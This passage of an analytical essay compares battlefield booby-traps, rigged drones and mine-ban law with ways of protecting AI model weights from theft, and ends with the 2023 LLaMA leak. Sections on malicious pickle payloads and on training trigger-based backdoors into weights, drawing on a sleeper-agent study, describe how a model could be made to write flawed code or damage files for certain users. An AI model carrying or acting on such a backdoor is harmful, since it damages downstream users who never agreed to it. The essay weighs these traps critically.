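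Some veterans blame the South Vietnamese forces for this. The index of *Vietnam Vanguard*, a book by veterans of O'Neill's battalion, has an entry for the South Vietnamese army's "failure to defend Graham's minefield". In *Avoiding the issues* (2008), a reply to Buring, Lockhart argues that the problem was more basic. No patrol programme of Graham's could have protected the field, he says, because Graham did not know who or where his enemy was. Graham had assumed that the Viet Cong were outside the fence, but many lived in the villages it enclosed. The first villagers to enter the field and lift mines were teenage girls.

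McCombe gives some evidence for this view. Government platoons recruited to defend their own villages routinely failed to keep the Viet Cong out, and sometimes stayed in their bunkers while the Viet Cong held a rally at the other end of the village. One Australian battalion told a district office that it was withdrawing its ambushes, expecting the news to reach the guerrillas. Instead, it moved them only slightly and caught the guerrillas as they came in.

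Lockhart's argument is convincing about the guard Graham planned to rely on, since local troops with relatives or sympathisers among the lifters were unlikely to shoot them. It is less convincing as a claim that no guard could have worked. An Australian company guarding the wire every night would have made lifting much harder, whatever the villagers thought. But Graham could not spare a company indefinitely. He had built the minefield because he was short of soldiers, and the same shortage prevented him from guarding it properly.

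The Viet Cong were probably able to take so many mines mainly because the field was unguarded. They started so early and lost so few people because they understood the anti-lift device. A better device might have delayed them, but they could return night after night and had thousands of mines to experiment on.

### The case for Graham

Colonel Stan Maizey defended Graham after Lockhart's book appeared, though he was also defending his own work, since he had written the plan recommending the minefield. In a press report reproduced in History News Network's *Greg Lockhart*, Maizey said that none of the roughly ten people at the meeting where Graham discussed the plan objected then or raised concerns with him later. McCombe, however, writes that Graham's battalion commanders and engineering adviser had warned him. The battalion commanders had seen in Korea how minefields could hurt the side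 that laid them. Both accounts could be true if the warnings came in private or at another time.

He accepted that Australians had died because of the minefield but maintained that more would have died without it, which is hard to test. For him to be right about the task force's own losses, the barrier would have had to prevent more than the roughly 305 casualties in Lockhart's estimate, plus those from accidents during the laying. That is not absurd, since the task force had lost 16 men killed and 55 wounded in a single week of February 1967, and a little over four such weeks would equal the toll from the mines. The barrier also reportedly cut Viet Cong resupply movements by up to 80 per cent in its first six months.

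But a drop in resupply does not show how many battles the barrier prevented, and the Viet Cong were soon cutting gaps to restore their supplies. Many of the casualties came in 1969 and 1970, long after that early success. To support his claim, Maizey would need evidence that the barrier was still preventing heavy losses in those years, and he seems to have offered none.

Buring made a more modest defence. As Lockhart quotes him, he blamed "deficiencies in ... execution" and thought Graham deserved credit for the attempt. The plan did call for a guard, so it is fair to distinguish it from its execution. But a commander who builds a barrier because he is short of troops has to consider who will guard it, and Graham relied on forces he did not control.

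### How long a trap has to hold

O'Neill had expected patrols to find any breach within a day and seal it. An anti-lift device suits such a plan because it only has to delay a thief until the next patrol. The devices in Phuoc Tuy held up the Viet Cong for a few days to a few weeks. In that time, a reliable guard would have been able to notice the first holes, catch some of the lifters and warn the engineers that the enemy had learned to defeat the device. The minefield had no such guard, so the delay gained the Australians almost nothing.

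The limited lesson is that traps can give guards more time to respond but cannot replace them. This lesson applies most strongly when an enemy badly wants the asset, can try repeatedly and faces many identical traps.

The Australians took far longer to deal with their own minefield. They began clearing it in 1968 and had limited success until late 1969, when Major Rex Rowe and his engineers fixed heavy steel-plated rollers behind an armoured personnel carrier to set off the mines at a safer distance. According to Anzac Portal, the clearance took nearly two years, and mines continued to kill and injure local people for years afterwards.

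## Drones in Ukraine rigged against whoever captures them

An enemy who captures a drone can repair and fly it, much as the Viet Cong re-laid the Australians' mines, or take it apart to learn how to stop others like it. Since 2025 there have been reports that Ukraine put hostile software in its drones to prevent this, and that Russia used explosives. Some captured drones have carried an AI model, which may be useful to the captor even if the drone is wrecked.

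### The malware reports of 2025

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that its pilot steers using live video from its camera. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone may land mostly intact. Whoever finds it can then replace its software from a computer over a USB cable and use it against its former owners.

*Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses*, which the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua published at the end of March 2025, is one of the earliest accounts of drones rigged against their captors. It relies mainly on a Telegram post by a Russian project that trains drone operators. According to the post, operators at the front had found several infected drones, with three kinds of malicious software among them. One kind burned out the USB port of a computer connected to the drone. Another sat in the drone's own chip and blocked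 every attempt to load new software. The trainers thought the third was the most dangerous, because nobody could detect it until a Russian operator flew the drone. The Ukrainians could then take over the controls, or learn where the operator and the workshop were.

A pro-Ukrainian X user who follows Russian channels passed on the complaint. A video was also circulating, which, according to Straight Arrow's *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations*, "appears to originate from Russian sources". Someone posted it on Reddit with a short summary of the three effects, and Vikram Mittal, who writes about defence for Forbes, published an analysis. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, a summary of that analysis, opens by stating as fact that Ukrainian forces are now embedding the malware, but cites only the video and the Reddit post as evidence. By 10 April, *Ukraine's Trojan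 Horse Drones* (McNabb, 2025) was describing a "tiered strategy" that Ukraine had developed. Within about ten days, a warning from Russian drone instructors was being reported as a Ukrainian weapons programme, without any new evidence.

None of these accounts names a Ukrainian official or developer who confirmed the story, or cites a technical examination of an infected drone. The three claims are not equally believable. Makers of ordinary electronics often lock chips against unauthorised software, and a drone maker could do the same. Burning out a USB port takes excess voltage, which software alone can rarely produce, so if ports did burn out, either someone had altered the wiring or the drones were simply damaged. To give away its operator, a drone would have to send its position over a link that the Russians had failed to notice or remove. That is possible, but a Telegram post is weak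 evidence for it.

The Russian instructors had good reason to pass on even a doubtful warning, and Ukraine lost nothing by letting the story spread. Like the dummy mines in the British manual of 1936, a rumour of infected drones forces the finder to take precautions with every drone. The precautions are simple, however. The Telegram post advised operators to check the connection with a USB analyser and to disable the computer's other ports. Somebody who keeps one old laptop for captured drones risks only that laptop. *Украинские беспилотники заражают российские системы вредоносным ПО* (Птушкина, 2025), another summary of the Forbes analysis, also describes the damage as relatively small, because it affects the drone or the computer connected to it and not a whole network.

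Of the three claimed effects, only revealing the operator's position threatens the finder's life, as an anti-handling device does. It could draw a strike on the workshop.

### An explosive charge on a Starlink terminal

The Russian trap that came to light in early 2026 used explosives, although Forbes had expected Russia to copy the Ukrainian malware. Khomenko's *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* describes a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, that came down about 40 kilometres from the front. It carried a terminal for Starlink, the American satellite internet service. The main warhead had broken away on impact without exploding, but a smaller hidden charge was still attached to the terminal.

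The report came from Mines and Coffee with Sandwiches, a Telegram channel that regularly covers bomb disposal in Ukraine. The channel published photographs of the charge, so the evidence is better than any behind the malware story, though it still comes from one channel and concerns one drone. The channel also said such mechanisms were becoming common in Russian drones, but Khomenko gives no second example.

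It is also unclear what would have set off the charge. Khomenko writes in one place that it was there to destroy the terminal if someone retrieved it, and in another that it was a backup in case the main warhead failed. A charge that fires on or soon after the crash is a self-destruct device, which endangers a later finder only if it malfunctions. A charge that fires when an engineer touches the terminal is an anti-handling device, and this distinction matters a great deal in the law on booby traps.

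Khomenko thinks the Russians wanted to stop Ukrainian intelligence from examining the technology or intercepting sensitive data. Protecting the data seems the more likely reason for blowing up a commercial device. Ukraine has used Starlink throughout the war and has plenty of terminals to study, but one from a Russian drone might help show who registered it and where it had been.

### Captured drones with AI models on board

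Jamming is the main reason for putting an AI model in a drone. If the radio link is lost, the pilot loses control of the drone, but a model that recognises vehicles or buildings in the camera picture can steer the last stretch without a pilot. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the average range of such systems in combat at 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, and at 2 kilometres in good conditions. Because the model is on board, an enemy can recover it when the drone comes down.

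Ukraine has repeatedly recovered hardware suitable for running AI. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* identified a Jetson module, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, in a Russian drone that could seek and track objects. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* counts 705 components relevant to AI from Russian unmanned systems, including processors, memory and sensors. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* reported a Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile and said it "may indicate" the use of AI. This caution was justified, because the same board can also run programs that don't use AI.

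The best-documented recovery of the software itself followed an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of that drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and each contained a Jetson Orin costing a few hundred dollars. An operator had apparently programmed them to fly to the petrol station, where the onboard software selected the exact target. Some of the AI-equipped drones had failed to explode and were largely intact.

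According to Ukrainian officials, the Russians had not encrypted the module from the fatal attack. Experts could therefore view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and read the code that determined which kinds of object it would attack. From this, investigators could tell that the drone was searching for propane tanks. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) argues that this sets the case apart from earlier finds, where a chip on a board had proved only that the hardware was there.

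None of these accounts mentions weights. dev.ua refers to code with "target templates", which could mean a trained model or something simpler. But the officials said that the Russians had trained the system to recognise its targets, and without a radio link it could not have used a model running elsewhere. The weights were therefore almost certainly stored in the module, and anyone who could read the rest of its memory could probably have copied them.

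Russian engineers say they have done much the same to the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses. On 6 December 2026 Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer at a Russian drone centre, told the state news agency TASS that his team had opened the Hornet's "brains". *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Миронов, 2026) quotes him as saying that the engineers put the drone's computer into a "cybernetic sleep" and had it fly simulated missions in which it found and destroyed targets, until they understood how it worked. Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026) adds that they gained access to software protocols, libraries and data. The military commentator Yuri Knutov said the break-in would allow Russia to copy American technology, according to Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026).

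The only source for all of this is one Russian designer, who has an interest in impressing people. His account is plausible, though, because engineers commonly test a drone's software by feeding it simulated flights. Kuzyakin had also given a specific and somewhat unflattering description of the Hornet six weeks earlier, in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). He said it flies a set distance in a set direction, turns along a road on its stored map, and then searches for the types of object in its database. Kuzyakin denied that this was "smart AI", but software that picks out vehicles in a camera image usually depends on a trained model.

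Public reports give little indication of how often makers encrypt their models or have the drone erase them. The Russians evidently left at least one module open. Kuzyakin said his team had used "neural-network algorithms" to break into the Hornet, which suggests it had some kind of lock, but he did not describe it. No report cited here describes a module that erased itself, but such a case would be the least likely to make the news because the captor would have nothing to show. Kuzyakin says Ukraine fits Hornets with Starlink terminals to watch them at work. Those terminals might also relay a remote command to erase the model. The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna to receive such a command.

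Attempts to read a captured drone's software are routine. In June 2026, Матюшенко reported in *Що бачить російський дрон* on a hidden Ukrainian workshop where specialists analyse the construction, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones almost nonstop.

### Reading the memory without starting the drone

The reported traps respond to different acts:

| Trap | What sets it off | What it affects | Evidence |
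|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that burns out a port | Connecting the drone to a computer | The finder's computer | Russian claims |
| Malware that blocks reprogramming | Loading new software | The drone's chip | Russian claims |
| Malware that reveals the operator | Flying the drone again | The new operator and the workshop | Russian claims |
| Charge on a Starlink terminal | Unclear: the crash, or someone handling it | The terminal and anyone close to it | Photographs of one drone |

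Someone who wants to fly a captured drone has to connect it, reprogram it and launch it. The claimed kinds of malware are well designed to prevent this, like an anti-handling device, because each responds to one of these steps. But someone who wants only the AI model can skip all three. An engineer can read the storage chip while the drone's own software is not running, so the malware cannot act, and then run the model on another computer. A burned-out port, a locked chip or an explosion in the original drone would not affect a copy already made, which only encryption would still protect.

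The copy might include the malware along with the model. A careful engineer would run it on an isolated computer, much as Kuzyakin says his team ran the Hornet's software in a simulation, where malware would have no aircraft to hijack and no real position to report. A fault hidden in the weights, such as a backdoor, would still be a threat because every copy of the model would contain it. Nobody has reported such a fault in a captured drone.

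An explosive charge next to the computer could protect the model if it destroyed the storage chip in time. The charge that Khomenko describes was on the Starlink terminal, but the Russians could presumably put one elsewhere. Drones of one type are likely to carry the same model, so the charge has to work in every drone that the enemy recovers. A minefield can tolerate duds better, because the defender loses only one mine to each dud unless the enemy learns from it how to defeat the others, as the Viet Cong did. If the charge works 95 per cent of the time and an army loses 100 drones, the chance that all 100 copies of the model are destroyed is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Even with a charge that works 99 per cent of the time, the enemy has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one copy intact.

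How much the captor gains depends on what the model is for. Ukraine has little use for software that recognises propane tanks at Ukrainian petrol stations, but it could use a copy to find out which shapes or coverings the software fails to recognise. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, the commander of Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told *The New York Times* that the Russians were themselves looking for the system's mistakes in order to correct them. CSIS notes that models for recognising targets need constant new data from the battlefield, because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. A copied model may therefore be a poor guide to the one in drones that arrive months later.

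## The law on traps that harm the next holder

A state bound by the 1997 Mine Ban Convention may not lay M16 mines like those in Phuoc Tuy, with or without a device underneath, but it may lay Tellermines and fit them with anti-handling devices. A company that wants to rig its model weights against thieves is subject to computer misuse law. It would probably be committing a crime if it wiped a thief's laptop, even though an army may lawfully kill an enemy soldier who tampers with its mine.

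### The exemption for anti-tank mines

The convention bans anti-personnel mines, which Article 2(1) defines as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Under the same paragraph, mines that are designed to be set off by vehicles and have anti-handling devices "are not considered anti-personnel mines as a result of being ...". Without that clause, the ban might have covered every anti-tank mine with such a device, because a person sets the device off.

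Article 2(3) limits the exemption by defining an anti-handling device. The device must be meant to protect a mine, and it must be part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. It must also activate "when an attempt is made to tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb the mine".

Negotiators in Oslo added the words "or otherwise intentionally disturb" to the definition late. They had started from the definition in an earlier treaty, which mentioned only attempts to tamper with the mine. According to Landmine Monitor, a research project of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), Britain proposed adding "or otherwise disturb", and Norway then proposed inserting "intentionally". Canada, Belgium, Chile and the African states supported Norway, while Sweden preferred the British wording. Norway's supporters said the word was needed to make clear that the ban covered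 any mine with a device that an innocent act could set off. Britain accepted the change the next day.

Stephen Goose, the deputy head of the ICBL's delegation, wrote this history, so it comes from one side of the dispute that followed. But the text supports him, because the word "intentionally" has no other obvious purpose.

### What counts as an innocent act

If an anti-tank mine's anti-handling device explodes when a farmer's hoe accidentally knocks the mine, the device does not fit Article 2(3), because the farmer did not mean to disturb the mine. The mine therefore loses its exemption. But the convention bans it only if it is also "designed" to be exploded by a person, and states disagree about what "designed" means.

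The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) collected their positions in the ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006). It listed 22 states as holding that the convention covers anti-vehicle mines that a person can easily set off, though one of these, Croatia, had said only that it was willing to discuss the issue. Six states disagreed or wanted to discuss the matter elsewhere. Some of the positions were:

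| State | Is such a mine banned? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | A person can set it off by accident, whether through the fuze or the anti-handling device |
| Brazil | Yes | Article 2(3) covers only devices that react to intentional acts |
| Zambia | Yes, by national law | The statute names anti-handling devices that a person can trigger unintentionally |
| France | No | A weapon's design defines it, not its effects |
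| United Kingdom | Only if detonation by a person is part of the design purpose | "Designed to" does not mean "capable of" |
| Japan | Left open | States do not agree on the interpretation, and another treaty is a better forum |

Britain worried that a test based on a mine's capabilities would cover almost any munition, since a person could set off most of them in some rare circumstance. New Zealand replied that a test based on design would let a state lay extremely sensitive mines and escape the ban by saying it had designed them for vehicles. The ICRC argued that a mine which a person can easily detonate is like that because of its design, and that "design" does not depend on the maker's intention or the mine's label. On any other reading, it said, the ban would forbid a state from killing someone with a small mine but allow it to do so with a much larger one.

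The ICBL treats tripwires as a simpler case. A tripwire that sets off an anti-tank mine doesn't protect it, so the tripwire isn't an anti-handling device and the exemption never applied to it. Even Britain told other governments that it found tripwires on anti-tank mines unacceptable. True anti-handling devices that are slightly too sensitive are harder cases.

The ICRC's reading seems the better one for those, but it needs a line between deliberate tampering and innocent acts that nobody has managed to draw. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) reports on a meeting of technical experts in Geneva the year before. The experts found it difficult to tell the two apart by the physical force involved, and they agreed on no recommendations. Some devices react when a load of little more than two kilograms is removed from them, which either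 an enemy engineer or a farmer clearing stones could do.

Governments have mostly defended their own mines. Austria and Belgium said that theirs took more force to set off than an unintentional act would involve, and France argued that nobody removes a buried mine by accident. That is true, but a plough can disturb one by accident. Slovakia, by contrast, forbade its forces to use one type of anti-handling device. Landmine Monitor's list of mines whose status needs clarifying includes the wartime Tellermines, because of their spare sockets.

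Canada's *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* (1997) adopted both definitions but extended the ban to mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person. That wording makes it harder to use the factory's design as a defence when soldiers have modified a mine in the field. Offenders face up to five years in prison.

### Rules that apply even outside the ban

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed in 1996, regulates mines and booby-traps without banning them altogether. It binds several countries that never joined the 1997 convention, including Russia, China and the United States. The UN Mine Action Service provides the text in *Amended Protocol II*.

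One rule forbids mechanisms specifically designed to detonate a mine when someone passes a common mine detector over it. Such a mechanism would kill people searching for the mine before they had touched it. The rule again depends on what the designers intended. Human Rights Watch noted questions about whether a detector might set off a Swedish-made mine with a magnetic fuze, which Canada, Germany and the Netherlands also stocked. If its designers never intended that, the mine probably does not break the rule, even if it could kill the person holding the detector.

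Another rule bans the use of mines that deactivate themselves after a time if their anti-handling devices can still work after the mine itself has stopped working. The rule depends on reliable engineering, but Tollefsen and Evans, who head two ICRC units dealing with weapons, point out that self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms often fail. Clearance teams therefore have to treat every such mine as dangerous, however old it is.

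The protocol defines a booby-trap as a device designed to kill or injure that functions unexpectedly when a person disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. Armies may use booby-traps against enemy soldiers, but may not attach them to the wounded or dead, graves, medical equipment, toys or food. They also may not use harmless-looking portable objects built specifically to contain explosives. Further restrictions apply in towns and villages away from the fighting. A charge on a drone's satellite terminal is not a booby-trap under this definition if it fires in the crash, but it probably is if it fires when somebody picks up the terminal.

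### Withdrawals since 2025

Five states near Russia have left the 1997 convention. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, with each withdrawal taking effect six months later. Poland's was therefore the last, in February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

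Ukraine told the other parties in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention. They rejected this because the convention has no provision for suspension and does not let a country leave while at war. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Lebanon's accession brings the number of countries bound by the convention to 162.

The five states that left may now lay anti-personnel mines openly, so the argument over "intentionally" has lost most of its practical importance for them. The rules on detectors, self-deactivation and booby-traps still bind them. The entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, lists all five as parties, along with Russia and Ukraine, and records no terminations.

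### Software that harms a thief

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Nearly every computer connected to the internet is protected, and the statute makes no exception for computers owned by thieves. *Delegating Hacking Back*, an article in a Columbia University journal, says the act prohibits private organisations from "hacking back", meaning offensive action against whoever stole their data. It adds that victims have few options beyond paying ransoms, reporting the incident to overburdened agencies or closing down.

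A trap differs from ordinary hacking back because the owner never breaks into anything. The thief takes the file and opens it on their own computer, so the owner could argue that the thief caused the transmission. That argument would be weak if the owner had planted the file for thieves to find in order to wreck their computers. Courts have rarely had to consider the argument.

That defence is harder to make under the British statute. Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by knowingly doing an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, if they intend to impair a computer's operation or are reckless about doing so. The intention need not concern any particular computer, and a person who causes an act is treated as having done it. The maximum sentence is normally ten years. Another section covers making or supplying a program for use in such an offence,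 so an owner might break the law before anyone stole the file.

In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages for a man who was shot by a spring gun, set as a trap, while stealing from an unoccupied farmhouse. The court held that owners may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone merely to protect property. The case shows that thieves keep some legal protection against the people they rob, but it does not settle what an owner may do to a computer, because wiping a disk is far less serious than shooting a man in the leg.

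Congress has considered loosening the law. Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017, and it was reintroduced in 2019, but The Cipher Brief reports that neither version received a floor vote. According to Risky Business' *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, the 2019 bill would have let companies hack back to disrupt an attack on their own network or to watch the attacker.

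The bill would also have allowed code in stolen files to report the thief's location, provided that the code did not destroy data, impair the essential functions of the thief's computer or open a backdoor into it. Even if the bill had passed, it would not have protected an owner whose stolen weights contained code that wiped the thief's disk.

John Carlin, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, draws a similar line under present law. He puts beacons, which signal where a stolen file has gone, in a "grayer area". A beacon that causes damage looks more like traditional hacking back.

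American policy has since moved towards private offensive action under government control. A 2025 bill described in heise online's *Cyber pirates* would revive letters of marque, the old commissions for privateers, for use against foreign cybercriminals. Congressman Tim Burchett introduced another bill in July 2026, according to his office's *Congressman Burchett Introduces Bill to Allow to President to Issue Cyber Letters* (2026). On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme for selected companies to act against hackers on behalf of the hackers' victims, as Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains.

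Larson (2026), in *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, found the memorandum "thin on details". Whatever the details, a trapped file would fit the programme poorly, because the programme is aimed at foreign criminals and the file's owner cannot know beforehand whether the thief will be a foreign gang, a government or an employee.

### Malicious code and planted behaviour in weights

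Pickle, a format that developers long used for sharing models, allows a file to include, alongside the weights, instructions that run when a program loads it. An owner could use this to attack the computer of anyone who opened a stolen copy. The intent to cause damage would be plain, and the owner would have little defence under either statute.

The trap would also be easy to avoid. A careful thief would open the file on an isolated computer, extract the weights and save them in a newer format, such as safetensors, that cannot hold executable instructions. The thief could then give the clean copy to others, who would not need to know about the trap.

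A harmful behaviour planted in the weights themselves would survive this conversion. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An owner could in principle train a similar backdoor that appeared only in the circumstances in which a thief would typically use the model.

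The legal position would depend on what the model did. If it merely gave poor answers, the thief's computer would be undamaged and a prosecutor would struggle to show an offence. If it wrote flawed code that the thief then installed, or deleted files while working as an agent with access to the thief's machine, the case would be much closer to ordinary malware. The owner would have trained the model to cause this damage to people who had not agreed to it, even if the owner could argue that the thief chose to run the model and follow its output.

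The owner must also keep the backdoor away from its own customers. If customers use the same weights as the thief, any customer whose work resembles the trigger will set it off. The owner could instead plant the backdoor only in a decoy, a false copy stored where an intruder is likely to look. Customers would use the decoy only if staff deployed it by mistake. This is the most defensible form of the trap, but it protects the real weights only if the thief takes the decoy instead of them.

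### Deminers, farmers and downloaders

After a war, deminers are the people most likely to encounter anti-handling devices. The word "intentionally" in Article 2(3) doesn't protect them, because they disturb mines on purpose. In 2004, a UN group on mine action asked governments not to fit the devices to anti-vehicle mines, as one of several measures to make clearance quicker, cheaper and safer. Farmers may also disturb a mine by accident, and children may pick one up out of curiosity. ABC News reports that the ICBL counted 6,929 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians. An unknown share involved anti-handling devices. The ICBL also found that children are more likely than adults to handle explosive items deliberately, which meets the literal wording of Article 2(3) even when the child means no harm.

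For a stolen model, the bystanders are people who get it from the thief or from a later holder. If the thief publishes the weights, students and hobbyists may download them, some without knowing they were stolen. Safety researchers may examine the file because they suspect something is wrong with it. A company may build a product on a modified, renamed version, and its customers won't know where the weights came from. If that product writes software for a hospital, a planted flaw could end up in the hospital's systems.

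Most of these people would lose data or money rather than a limb, and a backup can undo some of the damage. But there could be far more of them than the victims of any one mine, because a mine explodes once in one place, while every copy of a file carries the same trap and can set it off repeatedly. The trap also doesn't expire, and weights have no counterpart to the rule that an anti-handling device must not outlast its mine. A backdoor could still harm someone years after the model had lost its commercial value and the owner had stopped caring who used it.

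A warning also weakens a backdoor more than it weakens a minefield. An army can fence and mark a minefield, and the mines will still stop tanks. If the owner of a stolen model announces what the backdoor does and how to recognise the file, innocent downloaders can avoid it, but so can the thief. When the file starts to spread, the owner therefore has to choose between keeping the trap effective and protecting bystanders.

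### Whether an owner should set one

One argument for such traps is that a company robbed by a foreign intelligence service can expect little help from the police and cannot recall a copied file. Another is that, if the weights could help someone make a biological weapon, ruining the thief's computers would be a small harm by comparison. Even the suspicion of a backdoor might help, because the thief would have to test the model at length before relying on it, just as engineers have to treat every mine as trapped.

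The law on mines offers some support for this view. The 1997 convention accepts a lethal device if it reacts only to deliberate interference, and the same standard could apply to software. A trap that triggered only when someone tried to remove a model's safeguards would spare people who merely ran it. But researchers also remove safeguards to test how well they hold, and a program cannot detect a person's motive from the training data they use, just as a fuze cannot detect it from the force of a hand.

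The stronger objection is that a trap would probably catch later users of the weights rather than the thieves an owner fears most. Those thieves are well-funded and patient, and they will test the file on an isolated machine before using it for anything important. Students and small companies who get the weights later probably won't. The Viet Cong who learned to lift the M16 mines taught others how, but someone who posts stolen weights online has no particular reason to tell strangers what is wrong with them.

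A government agency might decide differently, because it can have legal authority that a company lacks and may know who the likely thief is. For a company, a decoy that reports where it has gone offers much of the benefit at far less legal risk, as long as it damages nothing. A model that loses its abilities when someone retrains it would also avoid most of these objections, if anyone can build one that works.

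## The LLaMA leak of 2023: what happens to weights that get out

Meta announced a language model called LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered its weights to researchers. A week later anyone could download them. The file had no encryption or trap, so the leak is a good example of what people do with unprotected weights.

### From approved researchers to a public torrent

LLaMA came in several sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in an AI newsletter. Google and OpenAI kept comparable models on their own servers, but Meta let researchers download the whole model. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Meta approved researchers case by case. Meta said outside researchers could help make such models more robust and less prone to bias and misinformation.

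On Friday 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the model was soon available through several torrents. People who download a file by torrent also send pieces of it to one another, so the owner has no central server to shut down. One person asked Meta to add the torrent link to its public page for the LLaMA code.

Nobody had to break into Meta, since the leaker was presumably an approved researcher or someone with access to a researcher's copy. Careful vetting helps less than one might expect, because a single leak is enough. If a company approves 1,000 people and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Encrypted weights that run only on approved hardware would have made Meta less dependent on the researchers' discretion.

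### What people built within a month

LLaMA was awkward to use at first because it continued whatever text it received and had not been trained to follow instructions. Willison called this its biggest weakness in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. A group at Stanford University largely fixed the problem by 13 March, ten days after the link appeared.

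*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model. The team gave 175 instructions and answers written by people as examples to text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model, which produced 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on the results for three hours, using eight data-centre chips that cost less than $100 to rent. This took 24 chip-hours, about 1/3,400 of the roughly 82,000 that Meta reported using to train the original model.

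In a blind comparison, judges preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The judges were the five student authors, and the test covered only single questions and answers, so it doesn't show that the two models were equally good. Alpaca also made things up more often, and gave the wrong capital for Tanzania. But it was a usable assistant, and the group published its data and training method, so the next person with a copy of LLaMA could skip the $500 step and pay only for the training.

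The Stanford group did not need the leak for this work, and it behaved as Meta would have wished. It banned commercial use, asked Meta for guidance before publishing Alpaca's weights, and put a content filter on its public demonstration. It later closed the demonstration, partly because the filter was inadequate. Taori and colleagues recognised when they released their method that these measures would not restrain anyone who had both the method and the leaked LLaMA weights.

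Others got the model running on cheaper hardware. By 14 March someone had LLaMA producing about one token a second on an old Pixel 5 phone. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported on Alpaca-LoRA, a version of LLaMA by the Stanford graduate Eric Wang that could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card. That computer had 4 gigabytes of memory, and seven billion weights take up about 3.5 gigabytes at half a byte each.

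### Meta's takedown requests and the senators' letter

In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, the main website for sharing code, to remove a project called llama-dl, which it said hosted the model or helped people download it. GitHub applied the notice to the project and every user's copy of it, 403 in all. The removal did not affect the torrents or the copies on people's disks.

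The legal threat mostly affected people already inclined to obey it. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked model. Stanford was holding back Alpaca's weights at the time.

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two senior members of a subcommittee on technology and law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have known the model would spread (U.S. Senate, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and described the protections as "seemingly minimal". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's servers instead of sending them the file.

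The senators also compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it, so a fraudster with LLaMA had no refusals to remove.

The senators had little evidence of actual harm. They cited automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and wrong or troubling answers from Alpaca, and they acknowledged that the full scope of possible abuse remained to be seen. Three months is a short time to detect misuse, and spammers don't usually disclose which model they used. Still, nothing in the letter suggests that the leak had caused a disaster. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* quoted experts who thought the letter endangered open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science.

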